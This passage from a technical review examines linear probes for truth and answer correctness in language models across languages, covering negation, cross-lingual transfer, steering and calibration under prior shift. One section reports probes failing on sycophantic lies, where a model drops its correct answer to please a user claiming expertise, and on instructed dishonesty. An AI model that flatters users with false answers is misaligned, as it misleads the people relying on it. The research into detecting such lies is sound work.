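Here m is an overall average, t is the truth direction, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and ℓ is an offset that depends only on the language. A probe with weights v gives this hidden state the score v·m + τ(v·t) + v·ℓ, plus the probe's constant. The language therefore adds the same amount, v·ℓ, to every score, and this amount is zero if v is perpendicular to ℓ. Otherwise, all scores in the new language move up or down together, which can greatly reduce accuracy at the English threshold but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC falls only if something else differs between the languages, such as the truth direction t.

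### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark's probes succeed on statements about Spanish words, but these statements are English sentences that each quote one Spanish word, so the result doesn't test transfer to Spanish. Marks and Tegmark computed a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones, and even within English, this direction depends on whether the statements contain "not".

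Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, the two sides swap when the statement is negated. With p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, the account can be written as

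h = m + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where m is now the average for statements of that polarity. A probe trained only on affirmative statements by the difference of means points along t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular, the part of its score that depends on the truth of a negated statement is

(t_G + t_P)·(τ·t_G − τ·t_P) = τ( |t_G|² − |t_P|² )

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still scores true negated statements above false ones, though by a smaller margin. If the two are equally long, it cannot distinguish true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem because the t_P terms cancel in the average.

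Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Gemma 7B, LLaMA2 13B and LLaMA3 8B. Their linear classifier was also 93.8% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios involving lies the model itself generated.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly on similar statements. On negated versions, however, its AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probe almost always ranked false statements above true ones, as the algebra predicts. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers t_G dominated, and the probe worked on negated statements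 too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

A researcher who chose the layer by English accuracy alone could easily have picked layer 7. The same mistake is possible with languages. In an online comment on the paper, Kretschmar asked whether t_G might contain a feature such as XOR(is_true, is_french), which is active for true English statements and false French ones. Language would then behave as polarity does above. If t_L is the part of the truth signal that flips between English and French, an English-trained probe would separate true from false French statements by |t_G|² − |t_L|². If t_L were longer than t_G, the probe would score false French statements higher than true ones. No English training set could reveal this problem, however varied its topics and sentence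 forms, because the language never changes.

Bürger and colleagues briefly tested English-trained probes on German statements. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* describes the result as some generalisation. This is evidence against a complete reversal between English and German, but German is an easy case because it is closely related to English, uses nearly the same alphabet and is common in training data.

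### Probing in thirteen languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They built three datasets that together cover thirteen languages.

| Dataset | What the probe has to separate | Languages | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | questions with true and false premises | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao | 1,200 |
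| SeaRefuse | questions about real and invented entities | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | about 1,200 for testing |
| TrueFalseMultiLang | true and false statements | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai | 6,085 |

For FreshQAParallel, annotators took an existing set of questions and reversed the premise of each. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?", which has a false premise, is paired with a question about when OpenAI released it. Each topic appears with both labels, so a probe can't succeed by learning which topics go with false premises. GPT-4o translated the questions, and linguists checked the results. TrueFalseMultiLang contains Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, translated and checked in the same way.

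SeaRefuse contains different questions in each language instead of translations. Xiao and colleagues made some of the unanswerable questions by replacing a name in an existing question with an invented one. For the others, GPT-4o wrote a short story about an invented person, place or event and then questions about it. In-language probes reached 93% to 97% accuracy on this dataset. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in writing style, because GPT-4o wrote most of the unanswerable test questions and the answerable ones came from existing collections.

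None of these labels depends on whether the model answers correctly, so they do not change with the language of the question.

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the last token's hidden state for every layer and language, then tested each probe on all eight languages. This gives 64 accuracy scores per layer, 8 in-language and 56 zero-shot. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

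Transfer in Qwen2.5-7B improved steeply from its worst at layer 3 to its best at layer 19. In a run with English, Thai and Chinese, average transfer accuracy on FreshQAParallel was 53% at layer 4, barely above guessing, then 66% at layer 5 and 86% at layer 18. Transfer worsened again in the final layers. It rose and fell similarly in Llama, but peaked nearer the middle of the network. This pattern matches the idea that the layers near the input and output are the most language-specific.

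Transfer also depended on which hidden states the probe used. With the last token's hidden state, average accuracy was 86.8% in-language and 84.0% in transfer. When Xiao and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a question, in-language accuracy was almost the same, at 86.1%, but transfer accuracy fell to 79.5%. The average probably retains more information about individual words, which differ between languages.

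Khmer was the hardest target for every source language. At layer 19, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English and 79% accurate on Khmer. The ten-point drop probably overstates the loss from transfer. In-language accuracy was lower for languages with little training text, so even a probe trained on Khmer probably scored below 89% on Khmer. An offset between the two languages' hidden states probably also contributed to the drop, since shifting them to the same average substantially improved transfer in the same paper's alignment experiment.

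Probes trained on Khmer lost the least accuracy in relative terms. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because the features separating Khmer questions are also present in languages such as English, while English has additional features that Khmer lacks. A probe trained on English would rely partly on those additional features, which would be missing in Khmer. This explanation fits poorly with the simplest version of the English-centred reading, because an English probe should have lost little accuracy on Khmer questions if the model had fully converted them into an English form by layer 19.

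Xiao and colleagues also looked for one direction that separates true from false statements in all eight languages of TrueFalseMultiLang. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which the averages of labelled groups are far apart and each group is compact. They ran it on the layer-19 hidden states three times, labelling the statements by language, by topic and truth combined, and by truth alone. When they plotted the statements along axes from the three analyses, each language formed its own cluster, the clusters had a similar internal layout, and a single flat boundary separated true from false statements across languages and topics. They found a similar pattern for real and invented entities in SeaRefuse.

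The plot is consistent with the additive picture, in which language shifts the hidden states without changing the truth direction. But LDA was given truth labels from all eight languages, so it was fitted to find a direction that works in all of them. Such a direction is easier to find than one learned from a single language that transfers to the others.

### What transfer shows about a shared direction

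An invented example shows how much each kind of result can establish. Suppose the truth signal occupies three coordinates of the hidden state. A shared coordinate averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both English and Khmer. An English coordinate averages +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in English, but 0 for both in Khmer. A Khmer coordinate averages +3 and −3 in Khmer, but 0 for both in English. Each coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

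The best linear probe for English gives the shared coordinate a weight of 1 and the English coordinate a weight of 3, because the English coordinate separates true from false statements three times as widely. The probe's AUROC is almost 1 in English. In Khmer, the English coordinate adds only noise, multiplied by 3. True statements still score 2 points higher than false ones on average, but the difference between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so the AUROC is only 0.67. The table compares this case with one that has no shared coordinate.

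| Probe | AUROC in Khmer with a shared coordinate | AUROC in Khmer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Khmer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on English and Khmer together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on English only | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Shared coordinate alone | 0.92 | does not exist |

A probe trained and tested in the same language does equally well whether languages share one truth direction or each has its own. Good probes in every language therefore show that each language has some truth direction, but these directions could all be different.

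Pooled training doesn't distinguish a shared coordinate from separate ones either, because if English and Khmer have separate coordinates, the pooled probe adds them together. The LDA result has the same limitation, and including more languages doesn't remove it, because a probe can add eight coordinates as well as two.

Only zero-shot transfer gives different results in the two cases. If an English probe beats guessing in Khmer, some feature that separates true from false statements in English must also separate them in Khmer, but that feature need not be truth. Familiarity with a name, which Brzezinka's probes detected in Polish, could also transfer between languages. Xiao and colleagues' reversed premises control for topic but not for familiarity, because "OpenAI released ChatGPT" is a far more common pairing than "Google released ChatGPT".

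Poor transfer is harder to interpret. The English probe's 0.67 suggests a weak shared signal, but the shared coordinate alone would score 0.92 in both languages. The probe relied more on the English coordinate because it was more useful in training. If the shared coordinate were weaker, the English probe could fall close to 0.50 even though the shared direction still existed.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about different kinds of truth within English. Earlier researchers had taken failed transfer between topics or tasks as evidence that models hold several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction may exist even if a probe trained on one domain doesn't find it. They propose that models contain directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those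 that work in only one.

To find directions at both ends of this range, they first trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which models lie about insider trading. After removing the general directions and some that only a few domains shared, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes' directions were highly accurate in their own domain but close to guessing in the others. The same procedure could be run on languages to separate directions that work in all of them from those that only a few share, such as Thai and Lao.

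Comparing probe directions by angle is a tempting shortcut, but it can mislead. Two probes may point in very different directions because their weights differ on coordinates that hardly vary in the data, and those differences have little effect on the scores. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity(v_A, v_B) = v_A·Σv_B / √( (v_A·Σv_A)(v_B·Σv_B) )

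Across pairs of domains, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates that data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow B's must separate it well too. The measure is useful for explaining why transfer from English to Khmer succeeded or failed, but it cannot replace Khmer labels because it requires a trained Khmer probe.

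### Limits within English

A truth direction shared across languages cannot generalize better than it does within one language, and results from 2026 show that English truth directions have clear limits.

Poulis and colleagues found that no layer of Llama 3.1 8B was best for detecting truth in every type of task. Probes could detect the truth of simple city facts in early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" only much later. A probe trained on easier statements also did poorly on harder ones. When trained on statements about whether two listed cities are in a given country, it had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that required counting over five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

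These limits make it hard to compare transfer results from different datasets. If an English probe trained on simple facts does badly on Khmer exam questions, the cause may be the exam questions rather than Khmer. Testing the same probe on the English versions of those questions would help separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the language.

Instructions in the prompt also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared hidden states for a bare statement with those for the same statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes trained on the two formats were almost perpendicular. A large angle alone is weak evidence, for the reason just given, but probes trained on bare statements also did much worse at certain layers when the instruction was added. With the instruction, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to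 simple city facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, compared with an average AUROC of 0.96 without it. Translating the instruction and leaving it in English are therefore different conditions in a multilingual experiment, and either could change the measured transfer.

The worst failures involve lies that depend on the user. Ying and colleagues tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to a science or mathematics question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie because it went against what the user expected. In both cases the AUROC was about 0.55.

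The probes failed the two tests in different ways. In the dishonesty test, the labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0. A score of 0.55 means the probes followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectations. In the sycophancy test, chat training seems to be part of the cause. Probes trained on four of the truth types, leaving out ethics, detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the versions trained for chat, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. If most chat training is in English, it might change the truth directions of some languages more than others, but these experiments did not test that.

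Training on varied data helps probes generalize. Ying and colleagues' probe trained on all domains did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had earlier found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, and that training on more than 40 datasets made them much more robust. The polarity example suggests why. A probe will use any feature that reliably indicates truth in a narrow training set, and only data in which that feature fails can teach the probe to ignore it. Varied English data can teach it to ignore features tied to topic or sentence form, but features tied to English require data from at least one other language.

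The English results suggest that ordinary probe training is unlikely to find a single direction that detects every kind of falsehood in every language. It is more plausible that a direction learned in one language often works in another for simple factual statements, in the middle layers and with a fixed prompt format.

### What the model uses

A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the effect on the output, as Marks and Tegmark did in English by adding a truth direction.

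Ying and colleagues found that general and domain-specific directions affect a model's answers differently. They added each direction to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability it gave the correct answer with the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio of correct to wrong probability by 0.05 on average, multiplying the ratio by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07, multiplying the ratio by about 0.93. The effects are small, and the general direction was trained partly on sycophancy data, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions. But the result fits the possibility that a general direction is only a sum of specific ones, as in the pooled probe above, and that the model uses the specific ones.

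A direction that decodes truth in eight languages could be a sum of the same kind. Schut and colleagues showed that steering with English vectors can influence text in other languages, but those vectors represented topics such as animals. A direct test would add a truth direction learned only from English statements while the model processes Khmer statements, and measure whether the model becomes more likely to label false ones as true. A direction learned from Khmer and a random direction of the same length would serve as comparisons.

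Xiao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models do not fully use the information in their hidden states. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models the false-premise questions from FreshQAParallel, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table gives the percentage of questions that the 7B model handled correctly.

| Language | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
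| English | 30.6 | 41.5 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 | 44.2 |
| Khmer | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Lao | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The hint should have helped less if the model had already been acting on the information the probes could decode. The experiment included only questions with false premises, so it doesn't show how often the hint would lead the model to reject a sound question. Another possible explanation for the Khmer and Lao results is that the model recognises the false premise but can't write a good answer in those languages.

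A detector can flag errors with a direction that the model does not use to produce its answers, as long as that direction correlates with truth in the language being tested. But such a direction may stop tracking truth in a new language without any visible change in the model's behaviour, and only labelled examples from that language would reveal the failure.

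## Answer-correctness probes on languages they were not trained on

Xiao and colleagues probed for labels that stay the same in every language. In 2026, Kyriakou and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the model's own answer is right, which can vary by language. They trained each probe in one language and tested it in five others without retraining.

### The probe and the data

The probe has one learned number w_ℓ for each layer. A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

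α_ℓ = exp(w_ℓ) / Σ_k exp(w_k)

The probe uses the weights to average one token's hidden states over all layers, then scores the average as an ordinary linear probe would:

h̄ = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h(t, ℓ)

p = σ(v·h̄ + b)

The w_ℓ all start at zero, so training begins from a plain average and can push the weight of an unhelpful layer towards zero. The probe applies the same vector v to every layer, which makes sense only if a coordinate means roughly the same thing throughout the network. Kyriakou and colleagues expect this because each layer adds to the hidden-state vector instead of replacing it. For Qwen3 8B, the probe has 4,133 learned numbers: 36 for the layers, 4,096 in v, and the constant b.

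They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and asked for short answers. They kept up to 5,237 MKQA questions per language, after dropping yes-or-no questions, those without a short reference answer, and those whose answer changes over time. Global-MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so they kept only the 4,215 questions that GPT-4.1 rated as answerable without the options.

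The six languages were English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues chose French as the main source language so that they could test the probes on Spanish, which is closely related to French, and on English, which dominates the models' training data. They also repeated the experiment with each of the other languages as the source.

GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer matched the reference, and a smaller version did so for most of Global-MMLU. To check the labels, two native speakers of each language marked the same 50 answers. Where the two speakers agreed, the judge matched them on 90.3% of answers. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.75 and 0.83 in five languages and 0.65 in Japanese.

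### Transfer from French and from English

The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, with probes at the last answer token. Brackets show the difference from the in-language probe. Sequence likelihood is a confidence score computed from the model's output and requires no training.

| Language | Model's accuracy | In-language probe | French-trained probe | English-trained probe | Sequence likelihood |
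|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.18 | 0.82 | – | 0.77 (−0.05) | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.79 (−0.04) | 0.81 |
| English | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.70 (−0.08) | – | 0.80 |
| Polish | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.74 (−0.08) | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.70 (−0.09) | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.78 (−0.09) | 0.81 |

The French-trained probe did about as well as the in-language probes in Spanish and Russian, and clearly worse in English and Polish. In Japanese, it missed most of the signal that the in-language probe detected, which had the highest AUROC of the six in-language probes. Small differences between probes are unreliable because each test set held only 15% of the questions. Only about 93 of the Japanese test questions were answered correctly, so the in-language probe's AUROC there has a standard error of roughly 0.03.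 The Japanese gap of 0.23 is far too large to be sampling noise.

English-trained probes matter most in practice, because most labelled data is in English. On MKQA with Qwen3, their AUROC was between 0.04 and 0.09 lower than that of the in-language probe. The next table gives their AUROC and this difference for the other three combinations of model and dataset.

| Target language | Qwen3, Global-MMLU | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU |
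|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.80 (+0.02) | 0.76 (−0.06) | 0.74 (−0.02) |
| Spanish | 0.77 (0.00) | 0.74 (−0.07) | 0.74 (−0.04) |
| Polish | 0.76 (−0.03) | 0.72 (−0.07) | 0.71 (−0.05) |
| Russian | 0.77 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.09) | 0.73 (−0.06) |
| Japanese | 0.76 (−0.03) | 0.64 (−0.16) | 0.71 (−0.02) |

Over all 20 cases, the English-trained probes averaged 0.74 and the in-language probes 0.80, so the English-trained probes' margin above 0.5 was about four fifths as large. This is good evidence that correct and incorrect answers differ in similar ways across these languages, though Datta and colleagues got a contrary result with other English-trained detectors.

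Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that probes transfer less well between more distant languages, and averages over both models and both datasets support this. English-trained probes lost about 0.03 in French, 0.04 in Spanish, 0.06 in Polish, 0.07 in Russian and 0.08 in Japanese. French-trained probes lost least in Spanish and most in Japanese.

However, each Japanese average depends heavily on one bad result, which comes from a different model in each case. On MKQA, the French-trained probe lost 0.23 in Japanese with Qwen3 but only 0.03 with Llama. The English-trained probe lost 0.09 with Qwen3 and 0.16 with Llama. The distance between two languages is the same for both models, so distance alone can't explain these failures. A researcher who tested only one model and one training language could have concluded either that transfer to Japanese fails or that it works well.

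Probes at the last query token generally had lower scores. For Qwen3 on MKQA, English-trained probes at this position scored 0.61 to 0.71 in the other languages. English-trained probes sometimes beat probes trained on the test language. With Llama, for example, the English-trained probe scored 0.67 in Spanish, while the Spanish-trained probe scored 0.60.

### Comparison with confidence from the model's output

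A probe that transfers is useful only if it beats methods that need no source language. Kyriakou and colleagues compared the French-trained probe with three such methods. Sequence likelihood is the probability the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length by averaging over tokens. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false. Verbalised confidence is the number from 0 to 100 that the model gives when asked how confident it is.

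They also tested Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means method, which they call the mass-mean probe. It does need labels, and they used French ones. The table gives the range of scores across the six languages for Qwen3 on MKQA.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| French-trained probe | 0.64–0.82 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.79–0.82 | 0.54–0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.30–0.69 | 0.12–0.26 |
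| Verbalised confidence | 0.67–0.75 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Mass-mean probe | 0.65–0.83 | 0.23–0.45 |

Sequence likelihood ranks answers about equally well in every language, including Japanese, where it reaches 0.81. Across both models and datasets, the English-trained probe ranks answers better than sequence likelihood in only 6 of the 20 cases.

Sequence likelihood is badly calibrated as a probability of correctness. In Japanese its ECE is 0.56 and only 12% of the answers are correct, so its confidence must have averaged close to 0.7. The score can be high for wrong answers because it measures how predictable the wording was, and a model can word a wrong answer fluently. The English-trained probe had a lower ECE than sequence likelihood in 17 of the 20 cases. The exceptions were Llama's Polish, Russian and Japanese answers on MKQA. For the Japanese answers, the probe's ECE was 0.68, compared with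 0.48 for sequence likelihood.

Sequence likelihood is the simpler choice when only the order of the answers matters, such as when sending the least reliable tenth to a human reviewer. If the user needs a probability and has no labels in the target language, the probe is usually better. With a few hundred such labels, a researcher could also convert sequence likelihood into reasonable probabilities, and the probe would lose much of its advantage.

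P(True)'s ECE almost exactly equals the model's accuracy in each language (0.18 in French, 0.26 in English and 0.13 in Japanese). A method that gave every answer a confidence of zero would get the same scores, so these low values don't show that P(True) is well calibrated. Its AUROC of 0.30 in Spanish means it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

The mass-mean probe, a simpler method using the same French labels, scored 0.83 on Japanese MKQA, against 0.64 for the trained probe. French data can therefore yield a direction that separates right from wrong Japanese answers, even though ordinary training did not produce it. But the mass-mean probe scored only 0.67 in French, and 0.52 in Japanese on Global-MMLU. Since its direction works better in Japanese than in the language it was trained on, it may reflect something other than correctness, perhaps the type of question.

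Results on longer answers are similarly mixed. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B and tested them on individual claims in Russian, German and Chinese biographies. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more of the unsupported claims with fewer false alarms. Guessing gives a score equal to the share of claims that are unsupported.

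| Detector | Russian | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Best untrained method | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Detector using attention and token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The hidden-state classifier transferred to all three languages, but in Chinese it did worse than a method that needs no training. The best detector used attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the probabilities of the most likely tokens, rather than hidden states. In separate tests on English, Shelmanov and colleagues found that detectors using hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while attention-based ones could train for ten passes without overfitting. They had no detectors trained on the target languages for comparison,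 so their results don't show how much performance was lost in transfer.

### Which layers the probe needs

Kyriakou and colleagues' probes learned to weight layers fairly evenly at the last query token. At the last answer token, they gave less weight to early layers and more to middle ones, where languages share the most. Switching the source language barely affected this pattern, and it changed the weights less than retraining a probe from a different random starting point did.

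A large weight doesn't prove that a layer matters, so Kyriakou and colleagues also disabled layers, three neighbours at a time. They did this in two ways. In the first, they set the three weights to zero and rescaled the others. The second relies on the fact that the probe's total is a sum of one score per layer:

z = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ (v·h(t, ℓ)) + b

They shuffled the chosen layers' scores among the test answers, which removes the information in those layers but keeps the scores in their usual range.

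Disabling middle layers lowered AUROC about as much in French as in the other languages, but it harmed calibration more in the other languages. Disabling some late layers improved transfer, probably because the probe had learned French-specific features from those layers.

Kyriakou and colleagues then set all the layer weights equal and trained only v and b. These probes performed about as well as the originals, so learning the layer weights does little to help a probe transfer. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so a plain average still contains what the middle layers encode, and v has enough coordinates to pick it out. Disabling layers in the equal-weight probes gave almost the same AUROC profile as before, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. The importance of the middle layers therefore seems to come from the hidden states rather than the learned weights.

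### Why ranking and calibration fail separately

Kyriakou and colleagues report that calibration follows a different pattern from ranking. Over all pairs of languages, it transferred best where the model was about equally accurate in the source and the target. Bayes' rule explains why the two could come apart. Let π be the share of the model's answers that are correct in a given language. The log odds that an answer with hidden state h is correct are then

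log [ P(correct | h) / P(wrong | h) ] = log [ P(h | correct) / P(h | wrong) ] + log [ π / (1 − π) ]

The first term on the right measures how much more typical h is of correct answers than of wrong ones. The second depends only on how often the model is right.

Suppose that π, the share of answers that are correct, is lower in a new language than in the probe's training language, and nothing else changes. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) call this prior shift in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*. The log odds of being correct fall by the same amount for every answer, so AUROC stays the same, but the probe is overconfident about every answer in the new language.

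A probe's AUROC can change in a new language only if the hidden states of correct answers, or those of wrong answers, are distributed differently there, which is more likely the less alike the languages are. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute the change to covariate shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines covariate shift strictly, as a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input the same. Under that definition, only an imperfect probe would give wrong probabilities on unfamiliar hidden states. If an activation pattern indicates a correct answer in French but is uninformative in Japanese, the relation between hidden state and label has changed too, which is a harder problem.

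The calibration evidence for this account can't separate the effect of the models' accuracy in a language from the effect of that language's distance from English. English-trained probes had a higher ECE than in-language probes, by an average of 0.05 in French, 0.07 in Spanish, 0.12 in Polish, 0.14 in Russian and 0.22 in Japanese. The models' accuracy falls in the same order, and linguistic distance from English increases.

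French-trained probes allow a better test. Both models were almost equally accurate in French and Spanish, differing by at most 3 percentage points, and they were 8 to 13 points more accurate in English. If accuracy were the main factor, calibration should have transferred best to Spanish. Instead, the average excess in ECE was 0.14 in Spanish and 0.05 in English.

One extreme case accounts for most of the Spanish figure. On MKQA with Llama, the French-trained probe had an ECE of 0.54 in Spanish, against 0.12 for the Spanish-trained probe. Llama was right 24% of the time, so the probe's average confidence was probably near 0.78. The probe still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, only 0.04 below the in-language score, but it scored nearly all of them far too high. A constant offset between French and Spanish hidden states would have this effect, and mean shift is the usual way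 to remove one. Qwen3 showed a milder version, with the same accuracy in both languages but an ECE of 0.20 in Spanish instead of 0.11.

### Correcting for prior shift

Where prior shift is the problem, the remedy is simple. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. With two classes, this is the same as adding a constant to the log odds. If π_S and π_T are the model's accuracy in the source and target languages, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

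log [ p′ / (1 − p′) ] = log [ p / (1 − p) ] + log [ π_T / (1 − π_T) ] − log [ π_S / (1 − π_S) ]

Qwen3 answered 18% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 12% in Japanese. The log odds of these accuracies are −1.52 and −1.99, so the correction is −0.48. A score of 0.50 has log odds of 0. After the correction they are −0.48, and

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^0.48) = 0.38

The correction lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.85 and a score of 0.10 to 0.06. For a probe trained in English, where Qwen3 was right 26% of the time, the correction for Japanese is about twice as large and lowers 0.50 to 0.28.

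One of the correction's three assumptions is that correct answers have the same distribution of hidden states in both languages, and that wrong answers do too. The drop in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.64 suggests that this is false for French and Japanese in Qwen3. In that case, adding a constant can lower the average confidence but cannot change how the answers are ranked.

The probe must also be well calibrated in the source language. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, an error in the log odds keeps its size after the adjustment, so a probe that is overconfident in French stays overconfident in Japanese.

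Kyriakou and colleagues' probes fail this condition by design. Wrong answers far outnumbered right ones, so they multiplied the training loss for each correct answer by the ratio of wrong to correct answers, which is 0.82/0.18 = 4.6 for Qwen3 in French. Suppose that a fraction q of the answers with a certain hidden state are correct. With weight w on correct answers, the average loss for these answers is

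−[ w q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

and it is smallest when p/(1 − p) = w q/(1 − q). A well-fitted probe therefore overstates the odds by a factor of 4.6, as if half of the French answers had been correct. Its score of 0.50 means a probability of about 0.18 in French and 0.12 in Japanese. The step from 0.50 to 0.38 is right only for a probe trained without such weights.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data in which 19% of tumours were. Balancing the two classes by resampling left AUROC at 0.79 to 0.80 but made the log odds too high by 1.32 to 1.50, where the formula predicts 1.44. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies a classifier has effectively learned can differ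 from those in its training data, and that researchers should estimate the learned frequencies from the classifier's predictions.

The third assumption is that the model's accuracy in the target language is known. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it without labels. Their method starts with the source-language accuracy as its estimate, uses it to correct every score, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a simulation, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on data where one class made up 10% of cases. The method estimated that share at 14.7% on average. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share.

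This method could make scores worse across languages, because it treats every change in average score as a change in answer accuracy. Applied to the French-trained probe's scores on Llama's Spanish answers, it would probably estimate that most of the answers were right and raise the scores further.

Labelling a sample of target-language answers is safer, though a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. With 100 labelled answers and an accuracy of 12%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the corrected value of a 0.50 score could plausibly lie between 0.30 and 0.45. The labels also have to be correct. In the check by native speakers, the automatic judge marked only 8 of 13 correct Japanese answers as correct. If that rate held for all of Qwen3's MKQA answers, Qwen3's true accuracy would be about 17% in Japanese and 19% in French, and a score of 0.50 would be corrected to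 0.47 instead of 0.38. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate that rate reliably, but part of the measured prior shift may come from the judge's errors.

A researcher who has labels can skip the formula and refit the constant b on them, leaving v unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues corrected their resampled models this way. Refitting removes any constant error in the log odds, whether from prior shift, class weights or an offset between languages.

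Temperature scaling, a common method that divides the log odds by a single number, cannot do this, because a score of 0.50 has log odds of 0 and stays at 0.50 whatever the divisor. Sipka and colleagues describe a version that adds a constant for each class, which works better under prior shift.

### Calibration before the last layer

Confidence scores taken from the model's output have their own calibration problem outside English, and the last layer seems to be part of the cause. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages, using eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The model's confidence was the probability of the option it chose. On a set of exam questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 in English and an average of 0.23 in the other languages.

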